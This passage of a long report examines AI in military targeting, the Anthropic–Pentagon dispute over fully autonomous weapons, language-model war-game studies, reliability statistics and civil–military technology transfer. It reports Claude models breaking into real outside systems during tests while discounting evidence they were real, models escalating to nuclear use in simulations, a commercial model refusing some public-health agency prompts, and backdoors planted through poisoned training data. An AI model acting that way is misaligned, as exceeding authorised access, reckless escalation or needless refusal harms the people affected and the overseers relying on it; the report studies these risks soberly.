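A single screen can also hide how little evidence there is. A target list, a map label and a set of coordinates look like three sources, but all three may come from one database entry. The crews of two Patriot batteries made a similar mistake in 2003, when they grew more confident with each report of the same false missile.

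Warning officers about automation bias wouldn't solve this. An officer who completely distrusted Claude might check its suggestion against the official database and would find the school listed as a naval facility. Connecting Maven to more sources helps only if their information was collected independently.

### Checks that could have caught it

The analyst's 2019 note was one such source. The analyst had looked at the site instead of copying its label. If the tool had been linked to the target database, the mismatch between the two could have stopped the strike, without any AI, until someone resolved it.

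A recent image is another source, as long as the person examining it doesn't see the old label first. Someone who has been told that a building is a naval facility may mistake a play area for a parade ground. A drone overhead might have shown children arriving that morning, though it would have had to fly over a defended coast. The no-strike list should have been a third source, but the people who kept it knew that it was outdated.

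Software can also enforce a rule about the age of the evidence:

date of strike − date of latest verified image ≤ 12 months.

Checking the age of imagery is easier than recognising a school because it only requires subtracting two dates. According to the Asser Institute, platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt staff to verify it. If the imagery was in fact seven years old, a 12-month limit on its age would have blocked the strike. The rule fails if staff can renew the date without looking at the building again. That is a real danger, since people had reviewed this building several times and left its entry unchanged.

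Some targeting specialists suggest automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy. A learned image model could similarly flag buildings that look like schools. Either method would make mistakes, but a false alarm would only cause a delay. If the software flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each flag took half an hour to resolve, checking them would take 25 hours, or about a day's work for three people.

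An enemy could exploit such a check by labelling a barracks as a school on a public map, so a flag should hold the strike only until someone has examined newer evidence. The reviewer would also need the authority to delay a commander who wants to hit 1,000 targets by the next morning.

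## The dispute over language models in fully autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the language model in the Maven targeting system. Its maker, Anthropic, had refused to let the Pentagon use it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Much of the argument since has been about whether a supplier may restrict how an armed force uses its product. The weapons exclusion also rests on a technical claim, that today's language models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person.

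### From contract talks to a ban

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, but they permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

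That autumn, officials who wanted Claude on a new Pentagon platform told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every AI services contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) and called the threats contradictory,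 since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law let him restrict only work on Pentagon contracts. OpenAI soon agreed to replace Claude in classified systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026). Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

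### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the penalties | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

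The San Francisco judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim.

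The Washington case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

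A final victory for Anthropic wouldn't put Claude back in military systems. The San Francisco judge made clear in March that the Pentagon could switch suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). Neither case requires a court to decide whether a language model can safely control a weapon.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a software company's management. Joel Thayer, quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

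There was also a practical worry about the time needed to get an exception. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed one. A crew facing an incoming missile has no time to make that call. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports that one exchange between the two sides concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles.

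Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Officials argued that the exclusions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought frontier models, the most capable ones available, were not yet reliable enough for them, not because he wanted a moral ban. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Anthropic has an advantage in judging Claude's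 reliability because it trains and tests the model and knows a good deal about how it fails.

Phalanx and Patriot can already fire automatically using hand-written rules, and Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude, which weakens the missile example. Most decisions that leave no time for a phone call don't require a language model.

The two sides may have been closer on weapons than their statements made them seem. Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that takes people "out of the loop entirely". If a model selected targets for 50 drones while one officer watched and could stop them, the officer's presence would count as human involvement in Parnell's sense, and Anthropic's terms might not forbid the arrangement. An agreement would have needed to specify which step a person must approve.

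If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, the exclusion would have constrained it little in the short run. But the department writes its own main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and can change it. Anthropic therefore had reason to want the limit in a contract, and the Pentagon had reason to refuse.

### The fear of a model that stops working

The appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic could not cause such a shutdown remotely. Undisputed evidence in the San Francisco case showed that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it has no technical means of enforcing its terms.

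A model can still refuse a task because of its training, and in a weapon an unexpected refusal could be as deadly as a false alarm. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military version of Claude has fewer restrictions.

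This concern is therefore also about reliability. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later ruled for the Pentagon. Their remarks are at least as good a reason to keep a language model out of the firing decision as to exclude one supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so changing suppliers doesn't remove the problem.

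### Language models in simulated crises

A frontier model is unlikely to run on a small drone because it needs large servers. A drone that consulted the model before every attack would therefore depend on a radio link that can be jammed. The model is more likely to be used in a command centre to read reports, choose targets and send orders to other machines. Experiments in which language models make decisions in a simulated crisis are closer to that role than tests of image recognition are.

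The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate, and on rare occasions they launched nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models' choices with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

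In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

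Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show that people would have done better. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure a rate precisely. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The effect of the deadline is more informative about reliability, because anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have misjudged its behaviour.

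Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave language models military crises to resolve and found that rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the models' built-in randomness did. Newer models may be more consistent, but testers would have to check each one.

The evidence on planning is more favourable, since the best program in the US Air Force's DASH trials far outperformed people. But an officer can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would carry it out.

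An episode from 2026 weakens a common objection to the war games, which is that the models may have played more boldly than they would in a real crisis because nothing was at stake. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

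These incidents are relevant to a problem that a weapon would face, although they were not weapons tests and are too few to give a failure rate. Suppose an officer tells a model that everyone has left a village, and a camera then shows children there. The model has to give the new evidence more weight than its instructions. The cybersecurity models failed at something similar, although they were very skilled at breaking into computers.

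### Why a very capable model can still be undependable

Tests of capability ask what a model can do, often on average or at its best. A weapon has to perform correctly every time it is used. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 70 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%,

chance of five successes = 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

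The first number matters when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as when a program checks a model's proofs, and the second matters when every answer leads to an action and nobody can undo a bad one.

Errors are more likely in longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task correctly only about 82 per cent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

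An enemy also changes what an average means. Let p be the failure rate in ordinary conditions, a the share of encounters in which the enemy uses a trick, and q the share of those in which the trick works. The overall failure rate is

(1 − a)p + aq.

Suppose the failure rate p is 1 in 20,000. If the enemy uses a trick in 1 per cent of encounters and it works half the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 200, a hundred times higher. Random testing might never reveal the trick, but an enemy who finds one will use it again.

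### What failure rate would be low enough?

Amodei's statement doesn't give a failure rate for Claude or an acceptable rate. A rough reference point is the rate of Patriot shootdowns in 2003, about 1 in 20,000 friendly sorties, which the Air Force did not tolerate. A language model deciding which aircraft to attack would presumably have to do better than that.

Showing this takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and bringing that chance down to 5 per cent or less takes about 3/p trials.

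| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 |
| 1 in 450,000 | About 1.35 million |

The last row gives the rate at which friendly aircraft would have made up only 1 per cent of Patriot's targets in 2003. A simulator can run a million trials, but the results hold only for conditions like those it simulates. A new version of the model would need new trials, since the old ones tested different software.

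A single failure rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are unrelated, about one weapon will make a mistake. If they all run the same model and it fails on the same unusual scene, there may be no mistakes for a long time and then 1,000 at once. Soldiers share mistaken beliefs too, but they are less alike than copies of a program.

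It would be unfair to demand perfection, since a model that wrongly attacked one vehicle in 1,000 might still be an improvement on soldiers who did so more often. To show this, researchers would have to test both on the same cases, including unfamiliar and deliberately misleading ones. Without such a test, Anthropic's claim is well founded, mainly because nobody has publicly demonstrated a low enough failure rate. The Pentagon hardly disputed the claim. Its stronger argument is that the government should judge the evidence. The government already tests each new Claude model before use and could run the comparison itself. If later models passed, a permanent exclusion would become harder to defend.

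### Should armed forces use commercial models for targeting at all?

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) would restrict these models much further than Anthropic does. They write about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They argue that policymakers have focused on whether such models might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and have neglected their use in surveillance and in finding targets.

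Critics of building military systems on commercial models raise two objections. The first concerns security. Companies train these models on huge collections of text and images, much of it from the public internet, where an enemy can plant material designed to make a model misbehave. A military system built on the model inherits that weakness. The second objection concerns privacy. A model trained on personal data can help to identify and track people, and an enemy who obtains the model gains the same ability. These critics want armed forces to keep their systems separate from commercial models, and developers to keep personal data out of training.

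Anthropic's exclusion would not satisfy them, because it let Claude help list and rank targets as long as people made the final decision. Replacing Claude with an OpenAI model would not satisfy them either.

The Pentagon can reply that it and its cloud providers test each model before using it, and that a deployed model doesn't change by itself. These safeguards work well against ordinary faults but less well against planted ones, since an enemy could design a fault to appear only in response to a rare phrase or image that testers are unlikely to try. A purely military model would give an enemy fewer chances to tamper with the training data. But it would have less data to learn from, which could make it less capable, and it would be just as hard to inspect.

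Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, welcomed Anthropic's stance but criticised the AI industry for overselling its products. According to TechCentral.ie, she wants human oversight of every military use of AI. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should ban generative AI, which includes language models, from controlling weapons because it makes too many errors for uses where lives are at stake.

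One objection to the ban is that language models have improved quickly, so a ban based on their errors in 2025 could soon be out of date. This is a reason to review the ban regularly, but improvement on ordinary tasks doesn't show how a model will behave under attack. Another objection is that a ban on "any form" of weapon control would also cover modest uses, such as turning a soldier's spoken order into a route that a rule-based layer then checks. This objection is fair for steering but not for identifying targets, because written rules can't check whether a target has been identified correctly.

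The human oversight that Cummings wants would also require officers to see the original images and reports, because they need these to notice what the model's summary of the intelligence has left out or invented.

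## Which capabilities carry over between civilian and military use

How much carries over from civilian to military use depends on the capability and on which part of it an armed force wants to reuse. The Pentagon put Claude, a commercial language model, into its targeting system. Ukrainian engineers had to retrain image models on drone footage before the models were much use from the air. Both technologies are dual use, but civilian companies had already done far more of the work on the language model than on the image models.

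### Six things that can transfer

An armed force can take over a trained model, the training method, the data, the hardware, the engineers or the evidence that the system is safe.

Hardware transfers easily. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin 2016), a SIPRI study, describes how the smartphone boom changed the cost, size and performance of cameras, motion sensors and batteries. Roboticists also gained a cheap 3D scanner in Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor made for video games. Methods transfer too, since the same procedure can train a network to recognise dogs or howitzers. A trained model transfers less easily because a new task usually brings distribution shift, meaning that the data differ from those the model was trained on.

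Data and people can be harder to move than software. In a 2019 speech published by Beyond the Horizon, military innovation researcher Maaike Verbruggen said that armed forces have plenty of data but have often not labelled or shared it, and that civilian contractors often lack clearance to see it. Engineers can change employers, but many in Silicon Valley protested in 2018 against working for the Pentagon.

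Evidence that a system is safe carries over least well from civilian to military use. A robotaxi's record on city streets doesn't show how the same software would cross a cratered field, or what it would do if an enemy moved the road signs.

Boulanin finds that basic and applied research projects are usually not distinctly civilian or military. Civilian and military projects diverge during development, when a team designs for a particular user. For example, soldiers need a radio that survives rough treatment, while civilian buyers care more about its price and looks.

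### The conversion rate

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, proposed a simple measure of transfer. If a civilian capability improves by x per cent and a military capability improves by y per cent as a result, then

conversion rate = y / x.

Suppose a new image model raises the score on everyday photographs from 40 to 60, and the score on infrared pictures of vehicles from 20 to 25. The civilian gain is 20 points and the military gain is 5, so the rate, military gain divided by civilian gain, is 0.25. Hickey uses percentage gains, which here are 50 and 25 per cent, giving a rate of 0.5. Anyone reporting the rate therefore has to state whether the gains are in points or percentages.

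When capabilities carry over at a rate near 1, armed forces benefit from civilian progress almost as much as civilians do. In 2024, Hickey judged the rate to be low for foundation models because they were not robust enough for many military settings, and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff before using them. Their developers also earned their money from civilian customers. In an earlier era, the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor had more reason to design for military needs because it received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA.

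*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of American military doctrine and defence news for language models, with 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open-ended questions. It also reports the same models' results on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, so the conversion rate can be calculated for language models. The table shows gains in points, with the conversion rate in brackets.

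| Change of model | General tests | Defence, multiple choice | Defence, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-30B | 5.57 | 0.83 (0.15) | 7.62 (1.37) |
| Qwen3-8B to GPT-5 | 18.86 | 14.90 (0.79) | 17.08 (0.91) |

For the smaller step, the rate is 0.15 or 1.37, depending on the type of question. The multiple-choice gain is only eight more correct answers out of 973, which could be chance. The larger step gives steadier figures and suggests that most of the general improvement carried over. However, GPT-5 helped to select the questions, which may have favoured it, and another language model marked the open-ended answers.

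Park and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on military documents, news, and questions and answers written from them. Its multiple-choice score rose from 72 to 86, compared with 78 for the much larger Qwen3-30B. Its average on the five general tests it took both before and after this training fell by about half a point. The conversion rate measures what an armed force gets from civilian progress, so it misses military gains like this one, which came from further training without a civilian gain.

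### How wide is the gap?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small" and think armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. In *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, Verbruggen (2019) argues that obtaining and using civilian technology is harder than people often assume. The civilian and defense industries have different business practices and few social ties, and many civilian engineers don't want military work. Armed forces must also modify civilian products to meet their own standards, and some applications, such as swarming, have little civilian demand.

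Verbruggen said that nobody can take an existing program, rename a few variables "and add a machine gun to it", according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare's summary of the article. Boulanin likewise found that civilian companies led the development of autonomous technology but that armed forces could rarely adopt it without substantial modifications.

These obstacles vary by country. In Israel, where most people do military service, 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans, so they already know what soldiers need. In China, public and private organisations are less distinct than in the United States, which most research on the subject has examined.

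Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that an engineer can quickly put a civilian image model into a drone, but they also warn that such models fail in unfamiliar places. Verbruggen counts the work needed to make the resulting system dependable, which partly explains why they disagree.

### Driving on and off the road

Self-driving cars can rely on lanes, kerbs, signs and a route mapped beforehand, but a military vehicle may have none of these. In 2021 DARPA began the Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme to develop software for fast off-road driving. DARPA's *Pushing the edge of what’s possible for off-road autonomy* (2025) describes off-road terrain as "significantly more unpredictable" than a road. The RACER vehicles have to drive without maps and sometimes without GPS.

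DARPA's RACER driving software has moved between military vehicles, including a 12-ton machine much larger than the rest of the fleet, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, used this machine to practise breaching, which means opening a path through obstacles. They paired it with a line charge, a string of explosives that clears mines, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*.

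A demonstration shows that a vehicle can do the job but not how often it would fail. Studies of individual components give some idea of the remaining work. *RoadRunner* (2024) tested a learned model that estimates how easily a vehicle can cross the ground ahead. Its average squared error was 0.0113, about half that of an existing system, X-Racer (0.0216). The advantage came at longer distances, since X-Racer already detected every hazard near the vehicle. Neither system could judge ground hidden behind a hilltop, and more training on road traffic wouldn't solve that.

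Some of the obstacles are mechanical. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes repeated drives of a one-fifth-scale truck over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres per second. In these tests, reliability depended on cooling the computer, compensating for delays and making the truck easy to repair, as well as on the algorithms.

Driving on an army base is much closer to civilian driving. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a contest with up to $30 million in prizes for commercial vehicles that could carry soldiers and supplies around bases. The Pentagon has more than 150,000 cars, vans and trucks for such work. Human drivers spend the first few weeks mapping approved routes, as a robotaxi company would. Fort Hood, one of the two test sites, has also hosted a driverless vehicle that had to work without a map.

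DARPA also held the Grand Challenge, a 2004–2005 desert contest for driverless vehicles that helped start the self-driving car industry. DARPA says in *RACER's finish line* (2026) that the contest's promise "is being fulfilled 20 years later". Commercial robotaxis were carrying passengers well before then, which fits Verbruggen's expectation of slow transfer. Armed forces have now started buying autonomous ground vehicles, and the Marine Corps awarded a $20 million production contract in June, according to Seck's *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026).

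### Recognising objects from above

Boulanin thought in 2016 that the software that internet companies were building to sort pictures and videos was fairly similar to what armed forces wanted for drone footage. He was right about the method, since Project Maven and Ukraine's developers both used neural networks of a kind familiar from civilian work.

The trained models carried over less well. A car may fill a street photograph, but in a satellite image where each pixel covers half a metre, a five-metre car is ten pixels long. Infrared cameras record heat, so their images don't show colours or markings. Ukraine's developers had to start again when they moved from roadside cameras to drones. In 2024, Maven's models were still much less accurate than human analysts.

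These cases show that military image recognition was difficult, but not how much of a model's improvement on everyday photographs carries over to military images. To measure that, testers would need to score an old and a new version of the same model on both kinds of image. Newer general models may have narrowed the performance gap between the two, but only such a comparison would show by how much.

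### Language models on military tasks

In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), a US Army research centre reported that early general models did poorly on Army tasks because of the military jargon. To address this, it trained three generations of its own model, TRACLM, from open models.

Companies have since done the same. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) adapted a small open model from OpenAI using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Their model runs on a laptop, so a unit could use it after losing its connection to a data centre. They compared it with GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two.

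FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the model, describe the other seven results as ties and claim parity with GPT-5. When a test is small, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality. On the questions for combat medics, their model made 32 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, which still counted as a tie. At high effort it made about 70 per cent more errors, which was a clear loss. Medicine is the subject in which a general model can learn most from civilian sources, so military training may help less there. The company keeps its questions secret for security reasons, though American military staff can ask to audit them.

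Knowing doctrine is easier than applying it. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 scenarios based on historical battles. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the laws of war, but small models designed for portable devices broke them in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when models were compressed to four bits per parameter or given incomplete information. Both conditions are likely at the front, where computers are small and reports incomplete. EdgeRunner's model also stores many parameters in four bits, but OpenAI released the original in that form, so its performance may suffer less.

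Civilian safety tests do not cover these failures. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found serious gaps. A civilian model can often refuse a question about an attack, but a military adviser's model has to answer if the attack is lawful and object if it isn't, so it needs a different test.

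### Cyber operations

Military networks use many of the same operating systems and programs as civilian ones, so a model that finds flaws in commercial software should need little change to be useful to an armed force. The strongest evidence is from 2026, when Claude models accidentally broke into real companies' systems during tests, without first needing training on military data.

The evidence on military cyber work itself is limited. EdgeRunner's cyber test has 142 questions, written by a former Army specialist without AI help, on subjects such as compliance, mission planning and responding to an intrusion. At medium effort the company's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Written answers also can't show whether a model would stay hidden in an enemy network or notice that a hospital shares the target's server.

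### Supplies and repairs

Military conditions can make hardware for moving supplies unusable, even though civilian companies move supplies every day. The US military shelved a Boston Dynamics walking robot that was meant to carry soldiers' equipment. SIPRI reports that its petrol engine was too noisy and that an electric version could carry only 40 pounds instead of 400. Better software would not have fixed either problem. Peck (2026) reports in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that the Army now plans to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley in Minnesota.

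Hickey also lists predictive maintenance, which estimates from sensor readings when a part will fail. A model trained on commercial lorries should work fairly well for army lorries of the same type. It would need new data for a tank or a fighter, and a small fleet with few breakdowns may not produce enough.

| Capability | What transfers | Adaptation needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
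| Driving on bases | Nearly the whole system | Local maps and approved routes | Weak: the trials have just begun |
| Driving off road | Sensors and methods | New terrain models, navigation without GPS, tougher hardware | Moderate: field demonstrations and tests of parts |
| Recognising objects from above | Methods and computer chips | Labelled overhead and infrared images | Moderate: wartime experience, but no matched test |
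| Answering military questions | Most of the trained model | Training on doctrine and tests of legal judgement | Fairly strong for written questions, weak for operations |
| Cyber operations | Most of the trained model | Limits on targets and tests on military networks | Moderate for breaking in, weak for the rest |
| Supplies and repairs | Planning and prediction methods | Data on military vehicles, rugged hardware | Weak |

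Later evidence favours Simmons-Edler and colleagues on language models. Claude was in Maven by late 2024, less than two years after such models became widely known. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote before useful language models existed. Verbruggen's account still fits better for machines that must sense and move in rough conditions.

Business obstacles have changed more than technical ones. Two of the five teams in the Army's driving contest pair a company known for military vehicles with a civilian one (Forterra with May Mobility, and Overland AI with Gatik). But the contract dispute over Claude showed that a supplier's objections can still interrupt a transfer after the technology is in use.

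### Open models in China and South Korea

A company that publishes a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, can't control who adapts the model. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT among systems for command, targeting and writing reports. They class it as demonstrated but not deployed, based on public information up to 2024.

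This is good evidence that Chinese researchers could get and adapt an American model, but weak evidence of military strength, because a demonstration doesn't show whether units use the model or how well it works. Outsiders would learn more from a contract to supply it to units. Hickey notes that armed forces usually test such applications in secret, so public examples probably understate the amount of work.

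Open models also move in the other direction. Park and colleagues used Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. A South Korean team that included staff of the arms company Hanwha Systems trained one of these models on American doctrine. The team says the result is for research, not operations, but the work shows that an open model's origin does little to limit its use.

### From military to civilian use

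The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best-known transfer from military to civilian use. The US Defense Department developed it in the 1970s and made the civilian signal less accurate to keep an advantage for its own forces. When the government stopped this in 2000, civilian receivers immediately became ten times more accurate. The Next Web (2025) cites a government-funded estimate that GPS had produced $1.4 trillion in economic benefits by 2019.

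The military version of GPS already did what civilians needed, so only an official decision was required to let them use it. Few AI systems are so simple to release. RACER's off-road driving software may be a partial exception. *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that DARPA considers it ready for commercial use. Farms, mines and forests also have rough ground, but a mining company would still have to test the software on its own vehicles.

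### How the design affects transfer

Programmers have to rewrite rules for a new task. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that did well in simulated city traffic, generates paths by shifting the centre line of a lane to either side. Open country has no lanes, so programmers would need another way to generate paths, though they could at least find the planner's reliance on lanes by reading the code. The Phalanx gun's test of whether an object is approaching would also work for a car's emergency brake, but programmers would have to change its speed thresholds.

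A learned model needs new examples and new tests before it can carry over to military use. Training can take fairly little data. Park and colleagues used about 107 million tokens (pieces of words) of military text and 255,000 question-and-answer pairs, far less than it takes to build a language model from scratch. Testing is easier to neglect, because an unadapted model still produces plausible output. A planner designed to follow lanes fails visibly in a field, whereas a recogniser trained on street photographs will still give a bunker one of the labels it learned from those photographs.

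Human supervision carries over to military use only if the staff do too. SIPRI cites a study in which keeping one uncrewed aircraft on continuous watch took a rotating crew of 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission controllers and 80 other people. Someone who has checked photographs for a website would need to learn about camouflage, friendly units and the laws of war before joining such a crew. Attention can fade after as little as 30 minutes, so an armed force needs enough people to relieve each other. A vehicle under fire can't safely stop and wait for help, as a robotaxi can.

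### Would limits on weapons harm civilian research?

Several governments at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have worried that a new treaty could hold back civilian innovation, since civilian and military systems share much of their technology. The concern is justified if a treaty restricts general research, published models or computer chips. Hickey calls controls on computing power a coarse tool because they reduce both civilian and military capacity.

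The concern that a treaty would hold back civilian AI is much weaker if the treaty restricts finished weapons. Boulanin advised diplomats to concentrate on the development stage, where engineers turn general methods into a particular weapon. A rule that a drone may not select its own targets would not stop a hospital from training an image model or a farmer from buying a driverless tractor. The rule could reduce military funding for research that also benefits civilians, but a driving programme like RACER could continue.

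Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the greater danger to research comes from leaving such weapons unregulated. As civilian AI becomes more valuable to armed forces, governments have more reason to limit publication, stop researchers from travelling and control exports. The United States already limits chip sales to China because of military and economic rivalry, without any treaty on autonomous weapons. This supports their argument, but it doesn't show that a treaty would have prevented the limits. Even with a treaty, governments would compete over AI for intelligence, cyber operations and economic strength.

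### Why dual-use technology is hard to monitor

A treaty also needs a way to check that states are obeying it. Hickey draws on a 2023 theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who identify two properties that affect how difficult this is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use. When it is low, inspectors need more information to reach a conclusion. The second is integration, or how widely and deeply a technology is built into both sectors. High integration makes inspections more likely to reveal military weaknesses that a state wants to hide. Monitoring is hardest when distinguishability is low and integration is high, as is the case for foundation models.

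Trained models are harder to monitor than missiles because a model is a file that engineers can copy or replace in minutes. Under a 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch crews destroy them.

Suppose inspectors visit a drone factory to find out whether a drone selects its own targets. Its computer may be the same one a civilian robot uses, so the inspectors would have to examine the software. That could reveal which vehicles the drone recognises and what might fool it. The manufacturer could also install a different version after the inspectors left.

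Hickey suggests that fine-tuning data, such as labelled examples of tanks, is a better sign of military purpose than general pretraining data, such as a large sample of the internet. He also favours limits on weapons platforms, because hardware is easier to identify than algorithms. For example, the missing antennas on Russian Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia showed that no operator was steering them. An inspector can check for an antenna without reading any code, but a drone that has one may still choose its own targets when the link fails.

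## Laws and proposals that treat learned weapons differently

A law on autonomous weapons can apply to a weapon because of what it does or how its software was developed. American policy takes the first approach. Some researchers want extra rules for learned weapons, because trained models fail in ways that hand-written code usually doesn't. The choice affects whether a Patriot battery and a drone that uses an image model have to pass the same tests.

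### Directive 3000.09

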